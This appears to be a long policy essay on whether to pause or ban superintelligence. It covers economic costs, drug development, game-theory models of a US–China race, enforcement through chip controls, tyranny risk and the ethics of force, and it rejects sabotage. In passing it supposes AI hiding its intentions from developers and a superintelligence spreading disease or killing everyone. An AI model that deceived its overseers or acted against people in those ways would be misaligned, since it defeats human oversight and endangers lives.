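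The same work can also be both defensive and dangerous. In September 2025 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, announced that they had used AI to design complete viruses. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. The viruses infect only bacteria and might one day cure infections that antibiotics can't, but a similar method could help someone design a virus that infects people. The AI model's developers had tried to prevent this by leaving viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. This is an example of fine-grained relinquishment, though anyone with a copy of the model could train it further on the missing viruses.

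Buterin concedes that some technologies will be hard to classify, but says this is no reason to abandon the principle. He is right about the half that calls for speeding up defensive technologies. If a government pays for a useless air filter, it loses some money, and nobody can use the filter as a weapon. But banning the wrong line of research might lose it a vaccine without its ever finding out. So officials can fund defences generously on fairly weak evidence, but should want a much clearer account of the danger before they stop any research.

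Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) opposes a ban on the grounds that only a "good" superintelligence could protect people from a "bad" one. This is a reasonable worry if a ban binds only some developers. But if a ban held everywhere, there would be no bad superintelligence to defend against. And since nobody yet knows how to make sure that a superintelligence is good, one built for protection might itself be bad.

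### Pausing electricity in 1880

Campaigners for an AI pause often say they favour technology and economic growth, with a single exception. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, replies that this exception may come to include most of that growth.

He relies on simple economic models. When a company buys more machines but can't find more workers, each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI could do the workers' jobs, a growing economy could build more workers as well as more machines, and those workers would help to build still more. In models like this, growth speeds up by a factor of ten or more. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that grows by 30% doubles in less than three. In the second economy, AI would account for nine-tenths of the growth.

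Barnett compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most others came to depend on it.

The history of electricity gives some support to both sides. In 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories, so people living through a twenty-year pause from 1880 would have lost fairly little. Their children might have lost much more, because if the pause had delayed everything by twenty years, Americans would have waited until 1960 for the electric lights, refrigerators and radios they had in 1940.

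The comparison leaves out the reason for the pause, which is the fear that AI might kill everyone. Nobody in 1880 had grounds to fear that from a larger generator. Barnett doubts that this risk makes AI special. He argues that farming ended the world of hunter-gatherers, whose cultures often perished violently, and that the future could still be valuable if digital minds survived and humans did not. He expects people and AIs to live together peacefully, and says he would accept the loss of the familiar world in exchange for progress. Few people would agree to that trade if the loss included their children, but someone who rejects it can still accept his point about growth.

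Supporters of a ban answer that people would keep the AI they already have. Under MIRI's draft treaty, existing models and new systems for particular tasks would stay legal. Some people who disagree with Barnett expect that if AI stopped improving in 2027, economic growth would still rise above 5% a year as companies put existing AI into robots and other products. That may be too hopeful, because engineers often train robots in computer simulations, and limits on chips would slow that training too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI abilities, and costs to industry and financial markets, among the ban's drawbacks.

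### What a ban would have prevented so far

General models have recently produced the most impressive results in mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October 2026, with an average of three hours of computing allotted to each. In computer science, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's general Gemini models, found a way in 2025 to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969.

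Both kinds of AI have contributed to biology. In 2025, a research assistant built on Gemini suggested that vorinostat, a cancer drug, might treat liver scarring, and the drug reduced scarring in laboratory-grown tissue. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained only on DNA, could tell harmful from harmless mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1 with more than 90% accuracy.

If a ban like MIRI's draft had taken effect when the draft appeared in November 2025, scientists could have gone on using the Gemini models behind AlphaEvolve and the liver research. But OpenAI probably couldn't have trained the models that solved the mathematical problems. By the figures that Scher and colleagues use, even gpt-oss-120B, a fairly small model that OpenAI gave away in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is five times the draft's limit.

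Specialised models would not all have been safe from the ban either. A rough rule is that training takes six operations for each of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each unit of data. The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so it took about 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how the draft's limits would treat new training on the same scale as some existing biology models:

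| Model | What it does | Operations | Under the draft's limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts the shapes of proteins | About 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |
| Evo 2, small version | Reads and writes DNA | About 10²³ | Allowed with approval |
| Evo 2, largest version | Reads and writes DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempt |
| C2S-Scale | Predicts how cells respond to drugs | Little further training of Google's existing Gemma 2 | Allowed |

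C2S-Scale, from Google and Yale University, shows how much people could still do with old general models under a ban. In October 2025 its developers reported that it had identified a drug, silmitasertib, that might make tumours easier for the immune system to recognize. In tests on human cells, combining the drug with a low dose of an immune protein raised the relevant signal by about 50%. A ban would have let scientists use this method with any existing general model, but not with a better one.

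So the ban would have prevented much of the recent mathematics but rather little of this biology. Most of that mathematics was unlikely to save lives soon, so it seems the first year of such a ban would have done little harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) suggest a reason for the difference. They see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on problems with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, the expert reviewers rejected the papers.

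One year is a short test, however, and the two kinds of AI are not fully separate. General models help programmers write the software for specialised ones. Evo 2's design also grew out of research on more efficient language models, so the draft's limits on AI research might have delayed a DNA model even where its limits on computing power would not. The loss from a ban would grow if general models became much better at biology, as Barnett would expect.

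Buterin thinks a milder slowdown would sacrifice very little. According to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he argued in November 2026 that better methods would let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what larger ones could do in two. He also said that slowing AI by a year would delay science by much less, because many other things hold research back. His estimate is for a limit on new data centres, so it doesn't apply to MIRI's draft, which would also restrict the research that makes existing ones more useful.

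### From discovery to treatment

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it 11 months later. Most of those 11 months went to trials and manufacturing. A smarter AI could have shortened the design work by at most two days. But the company could work that fast only because scientists had already spent decades studying mRNA and coronaviruses, and a smarter AI might have shortened that research.

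Drugs for chronic diseases take longer to test. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and to design the drug rentosertib. It had a candidate in about 18 months. The first person took the drug in 2021, and in June 2025 the company published encouraging results from a trial with 71 patients, too few to show that the drug works. A treatment for ageing could take even longer to test, because doctors would have to wait to see whether it extended people's lives.

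Suppose it takes five years to find a drug and eight to test it. An AI that cut the search to one year would bring the drug to patients four years sooner. A reform that cut the testing to four years would save them just as much time, without any new AI. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask how far testing can be shortened, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. Buterin thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious, and complains about delays in approving Covid vaccines and tests.

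He also mentions malaria vaccines. The main trial of the first one ended in 2014, but the World Health Organization did not recommend it for wide use until 2021, after pilot programmes in three African countries. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. The vaccine prevents only some cases, but children could have received it sooner without any advance in AI. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year even though doctors can cure most cases with existing drugs.

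Hospitals also have to use AI well. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses software that American hospitals bought to warn of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at one hospital system, it missed about two-thirds of cases.

Greater intelligence would still help with diseases that nobody understands. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because scientists were wrong about the disease. An AI that understood Alzheimer's disease well enough to choose the right drug target could save more time than any reform of the trials. A long ban would delay benefits like this one the most. Over a few years, though, better institutions could probably save more lives than better AI, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't prevent anyone from improving those institutions.

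### Resilience and recovery

Kapoor and colleagues apply this way of thinking to the dangers of AI as well as its benefits. They criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's harshest critics share this belief and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. They also criticize people who want to protect existing professions and rules from any change. Because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available, they argue that society needs many kinds of defence, of which resilience is the most neglected. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

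In practice this would mean much of what Buterin wants, such as secure software and clean indoor air, and hospitals and power grids that keep running during an attack. Unlike a ban, it would benefit people even if superintelligence never arrives, and it doesn't depend on finding every secret laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

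But people can recover from a disaster only if some of them survive it. Buterin observes that one version of a civilization's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, and cites the ozone layer. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy it, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. That 13-year delay still left time to fix the problem because the damage was slow and partial, whereas an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to build the next version.

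Resilience could still help before that point. An AI that tried to spread an engineered disease would have a harder time in a world with clean air and quick vaccines, and less capable AIs might fail. But a superintelligence could look for whatever people had failed to protect. Nielsen argued that the only protection against some dangers may be to prevent the research. Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and Buterin would use that time to protect the world from cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

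## Enforcement, force and the risk that a halt becomes permanent

A delay gives people time to secure their computers and clean their air only if AI developers everywhere keep to it. Every country might gain from a worldwide halt, but each might gain more by secretly breaking it, so a halt probably needs inspectors and penalties. Some critics think governments strong enough to enforce a halt would be more dangerous than the AI.

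### The incentive to defect

Suppose the United States and China are equally good at building AI. Each chooses either to race towards superintelligence or to pause until it can build one safely. Winning safely is worth 100 points and losing to the other country is worth 0, while a catastrophe leaves both at −100. The table shows each country's average result, with the American one first:

| | China pauses | China races |
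| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States pauses | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| The United States races | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

Both countries would rather pause together than race together, since each would get 50 points instead of 28. But if China pauses, the United States can get 57 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 28 by racing too and only 6 by pausing. Racing is better for the United States either way, and China is in the same position, so both race and end up with 28. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

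If a country lost more than about 7 points to sanctions for breaking the pause, both countries would do better to keep to it. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

Companies have the same problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that a firm that holds back for even a week can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

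### When a pause serves a country's own interest

The figures in the table follow from a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. (Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.) In the model, two countries choose once between racing and pausing. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of experts, while one that pauses and still wins has no such risk. But racing is faster, so with the values used here, a country that races against an equal that pauses wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

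The result depends mostly on how bad a catastrophe would be:

| Result for one country | Catastrophe at −100 | Catastrophe at −300 | Catastrophe at −1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 57 | 33 | −53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 6 | −19 | −104 |
| Both race | 28 | −3 | −108 |
| Its best choice | Race | Do what the rival does | Pause |

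In the middle column, each country wants to pause only if the other does. Inspectors would help here even without penalties, because each country mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. In the last column, a country should pause whatever its rival does.

The general condition for keeping to a joint pause is

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *P* − 1.

*C* is the harm from a catastrophe on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, and *r* is the 15% risk from racing. *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much more the winner gains than the loser, and *σ* measures uncertainty. With *W* at 1, *σ* at 0.1 and two equal countries, *C* has to be at least 1.59, or −159 points in the tables. If the loser still got 30 points because the benefits spread, a catastrophe worth −81 points would be enough.

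A country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both race, it has little need for extra speed and should pause even if its rival does not. The rival should still race unless the payoff from a catastrophe is below about −390.

Roussel and colleagues say that *σ* covers uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so it measures how far luck decides the winner. A more serious limitation is that, in the model, pausing removes all the danger and somebody still builds superintelligence, so the model supports a temporary moratorium much better than a permanent ban. It also leaves out other countries, which would probably make a pause harder to keep, and elections, which reward leaders for thinking about the next few years.

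Governments act on the danger they perceive, and the paper argues that they are taking that danger more seriously. Its evidence includes opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But it concedes that there is little room for a moratorium now, and Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

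People who want a pause disagree about what to do in the meantime. In November 2026 Scott Alexander criticized campaigners who say that worried companies and countries should stop even if their rivals continue. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, in which case people will depend on the companies that take safety seriously. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. In the model, Mowshowitz is right if a catastrophe is bad enough. If it is less bad, a country that stops alone mostly just lets its rival win the race.

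### Catching cheats

In 2023 Brookings argued that an AI moratorium would be nearly impossible to police without whistleblowers. Data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses, unlike uranium, which is rare and has few. The US government would probably have to ask companies and universities to certify that they were complying, and the government had no easy way even to list them.

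That objection is weaker against the largest projects. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. The article comes from members of a group of more than two dozen researchers who proposed a "hardwired pause" in October 2026. Under the proposal, factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would phase out the old chips, perhaps keeping a few in internationally run research centres.

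Much of the enforcement would then happen at a few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Mint concedes that nobody may be able to detect a person training a small model on one computer. It says the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

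Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security firm Gladstone AI, is more pessimistic. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal only after an AI accident that kills many people. He says nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. If he is right, governments should develop that technology now, because leaders frightened into a deal will have no time to invent it.

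### Whether enforcement would lead to tyranny

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably require a world government, because a country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. Governments haven't managed to eliminate tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller, so he doubted that they could maintain a pause by agreement. They might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

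Training also keeps getting cheaper. If better chips halve the cost every two and a half years and better methods halve it every nine months, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $6,000 in ten years. Barnett thought that stopping such cheap projects could eventually require a worldwide police state. He cited an example from Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, where everyone has to wear a necklace with cameras and microphones that officials can check. He feared that the damage would outlast the pause, much as communist rule still affects how eastern Germans vote.

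Nora Belrose similarly argued that a global pause was unlikely and that, if one succeeded, the institutions enforcing it would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely.

Apart from his claims about the Antichrist, Peter Thiel also argues that stagnation itself leads to tyranny, because when an economy stops growing, people can gain only at one another's expense. But a pause in training new models wouldn't stop growth if companies kept finding uses for existing ones. Thiel also thinks a regulator can rule the world without a world state, and he gives the FDA and the American nuclear regulator as examples because other countries tend to follow their decisions. However, China builds many reactors without American permission.

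Barnett and Belrose's argument is much stronger against an indefinite halt than against a short one. Suppose that enforcing a halt has a 0.1% chance each year of leading to permanent tyranny. The total risk is about 1% after ten years, 5% after fifty and 63% after a thousand. If the halt lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, and tyranny were as bad as extinction, the added risk of tyranny would equal the reduction in extinction risk after about 80 years. Nobody knows the real figures, but the total risk of tyranny grows for as long as the halt lasts. The falling cost of training makes this worse, because inspections would have to become more intrusive.

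Scher and colleagues reply that arms control has worked without a world state. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and international inspectors visit their nuclear sites. Free countries also accept close inspection at home. The US government keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and a slaughterhouse can't operate without an inspector present. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped to pay its weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Paying scientists to change fields is a gentler way to enforce a research ban than imprisoning them.

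Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty. It mostly credits American power with limiting the spread of these weapons, because many allies went without them when the United States promised to defend them. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty alone is enough, but it also shows that powerful states can slow the spread of a weapon without ruling the world. Governments that feared that a single superintelligence could kill everyone would still be tempted to watch people much more closely than nuclear inspectors do.

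Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger of tyranny is greater without a halt. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, between one and ten people might control it, with hardly any public oversight. They admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and suggest limiting that power by law and sharing it between countries. However, their draft would allow less intrusive inspections of military and intelligence data centres, which is worrying because a would-be dictator would most like to use those facilities.

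A government can halt AI without being a police state. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Claude Fable model for about three weeks. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed this as proof that a state can act, although he thought it had acted for bad reasons. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, called it "a small tyranny" because such loosely governed power looked selective and almost vengeful. Both descriptions seem fair, since the government stopped one company easily and the law did little to make it explain itself.

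### Whether anyone would lift the pause

Some critics fear that after a halt, people would be unable or unwilling to resume research. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, an essay from November 30, 2026, the LessWrong writer wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on better chips and growing investment. Chips improve slowly, so recent progress has come mostly from investment, which continues because investors expect more of it. A pause would break that momentum and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding for AI. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

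Investment in AI fell during the AI winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, and investors came back when the technology improved. Companies would also keep earning money from existing models during a pause, so they would still have a reason to buy chips. The objection that investment would collapse conflicts with Belrose's worry that chips would pile up during a pause and AI would then improve in a sudden jump, because less investment would mean fewer new chips.

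Politics is a more likely reason for a pause to last. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no set end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. They never reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. A pause on AI might win new supporters in the same way, such as workers who feared for their jobs. Barnett also thought that developers required to prove their systems safe might not manage it for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions from them.

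The ban's opponents sometimes say both that nobody could enforce it and that it would last forever. Belrose avoids this inconsistency by claiming only that a halt would be terrible if it succeeded. But a halt can last without a police state. The one on human cloning has lasted nearly 30 years because few people want what it forbids. A halt on AI could last that way only if people stopped wanting better AI, which seems unlikely while AI is making companies and countries richer.

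Campaigners have proposed several ways for a halt to end. The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" describes the United States and China pausing for a couple of years, though Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" because world leaders suddenly set aside their own interests. The hardwired pause would last about ten years. Scher and colleagues would lift their ban once alignment research had succeeded for years and experts agreed on its methods.

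A fixed end date protects people from a permanent halt, but it may come before AI is safe. A halt that lasts until safety conditions are met may never end. Brookings expected that even with a six-month pause, some people would want to extend it, some to lift it and some to rewrite the rules, and that companies would be unable to plan.

The treaty's voting rule also matters, because if the vote must be unanimous, a single government can keep the halt going forever by refusing to lift it, or end it too soon by refusing to renew it, depending on which decision requires the vote. A pause that lapsed after ten years unless a large majority renewed it would avoid the worst of both problems, at least if independent scientists could publish evidence against the pause.

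### Destruction by states

People can destroy research without violence. In 1996 the World Health Assembly decided that the last known stocks of smallpox virus, held in one American and one Russian laboratory, should be destroyed in 1999. It has postponed their destruction ever since, partly because scientists wanted the virus to test drugs and vaccines. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from manufactured DNA, so destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone.

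A government has a good case for destroying an AI model if keeping it is dangerous and people could recreate anything valuable later. But the model may be the best evidence of whether the danger is real. A fair law would let independent scientists study it first, if they could do so safely.

Enforcing a halt by force raises harder questions. Philosophers who write about war commonly ask whether an attack is necessary, likely to succeed and ordered by a legitimate authority, and whether the good it does is in proportion to the harm.

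In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country that stayed out of his proposed halt was building a large cluster of chips. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this went well beyond an enforceable treaty, because it meant attacking countries that had never signed.

Using force to impose a halt raises a serious problem of authority. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The United States and China could seek that approval for strikes on most countries, but they are also the two countries most able to build a superintelligence, and each could veto a strike on itself.

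A strike would be necessary only if milder measures had failed. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy, sanctions and cutting off the supply of chips, and would allow states to disrupt a project if those didn't work. A large training run takes months, so there would often be time to try the milder measures first.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* attacked the proposal as disproportionate because Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than a nuclear war his policy might start. Suppose a strike on an AI project had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, or 50 million expected deaths. The strike would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points to save more lives than that. Someone who thinks the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone could accept the strike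 if it ended the project.

Bombing a data centre might not stop a country's AI research for long. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Security Council condemned the attack. Iraq then put much more effort into a secret nuclear weapons programme, and some historians think the bombing was the reason. A country that lost a data centre might likewise build the next one underground. The strike would then have risked a war to delay the research by a year or two, which would be worthwhile only if people could use that time to make AI much safer.

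Governments can also be wrong about the danger. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs working with Britain sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany for nuclear research, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. The saboteurs had legitimate authority, a Nazi atomic bomb would have been a catastrophe, and the attack was reasonable given what the Allies knew. But it probably prevented nothing, because German scientists were nowhere near building a bomb.

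Harris thinks some of this is better left unsaid. When Shapira asked him whether the United States should prepare bombs in case a data centre went rogue, he replied that this was one of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, because "certain things don't have to be said". Silence might avoid provoking China, but a threat can deter a country only if its leaders know about it, and citizens can't consent to a policy that nobody has described to them.

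### Private sabotage and Kaczynski

A private saboteur has no authority to impose a halt. Nobody elected him, no court can review his decision, and he can't offer to stop in return for a treaty. He would also be unlikely to succeed, because wrecking one laboratory would leave its rivals free to continue, and sympathy for the victims would probably turn the public against a halt. Violence is also unnecessary while people can campaign, vote and support bills before Congress. If governments responded to sabotage with more surveillance, it would bring the tyranny that critics fear without stopping AI.

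Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), he argued that modern technology destroys freedom and that no reform could prevent this. He called for a revolution against the whole industrial system. If the system broke down, he wanted people to smash the factories and burn the technical books so that nobody could rebuild it.

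In his 2000 essay, Joy quoted a passage by Kaczynski and admitted seeing some merit in it, but he called Kaczynski's bombings criminally insane. One of them had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy wanted scientists and governments to agree openly to give up a few dangerous technologies, whereas Kaczynski wanted to take nearly all technology from everyone by force.

Kaczynski's programme also fails every other test. It was unnecessary, since people can restrain particular technologies, as they have with human cloning. It had almost no chance of success, because no group of bombers could have brought down industry in every country at once. It was also disproportionate, because about half of the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic fertilizer, so a sudden collapse of industry would kill billions. Kaczynski acknowledged that many people would die. Critics exaggerate when they say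 that a pause in AI would bring a new dark age, but the phrase accurately describes what Kaczynski wanted.

Critics sometimes ask why people who expect AI to kill everyone don't turn to violence. Campaigners for a ban answer that it would be wrong and wouldn't work. PauseAI tells its volunteers to protest peacefully. In the forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a supporter of Yudkowsky's proposal warned that the need for strong treaties didn't justify other ideas that sound equally extreme. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that no extreme and unethical act would save the world. His argument for a ban leads to the same conclusion, because if anyone anywhere can build the machine that kills everyone, sabotaging one company would hardly make anyone safer.
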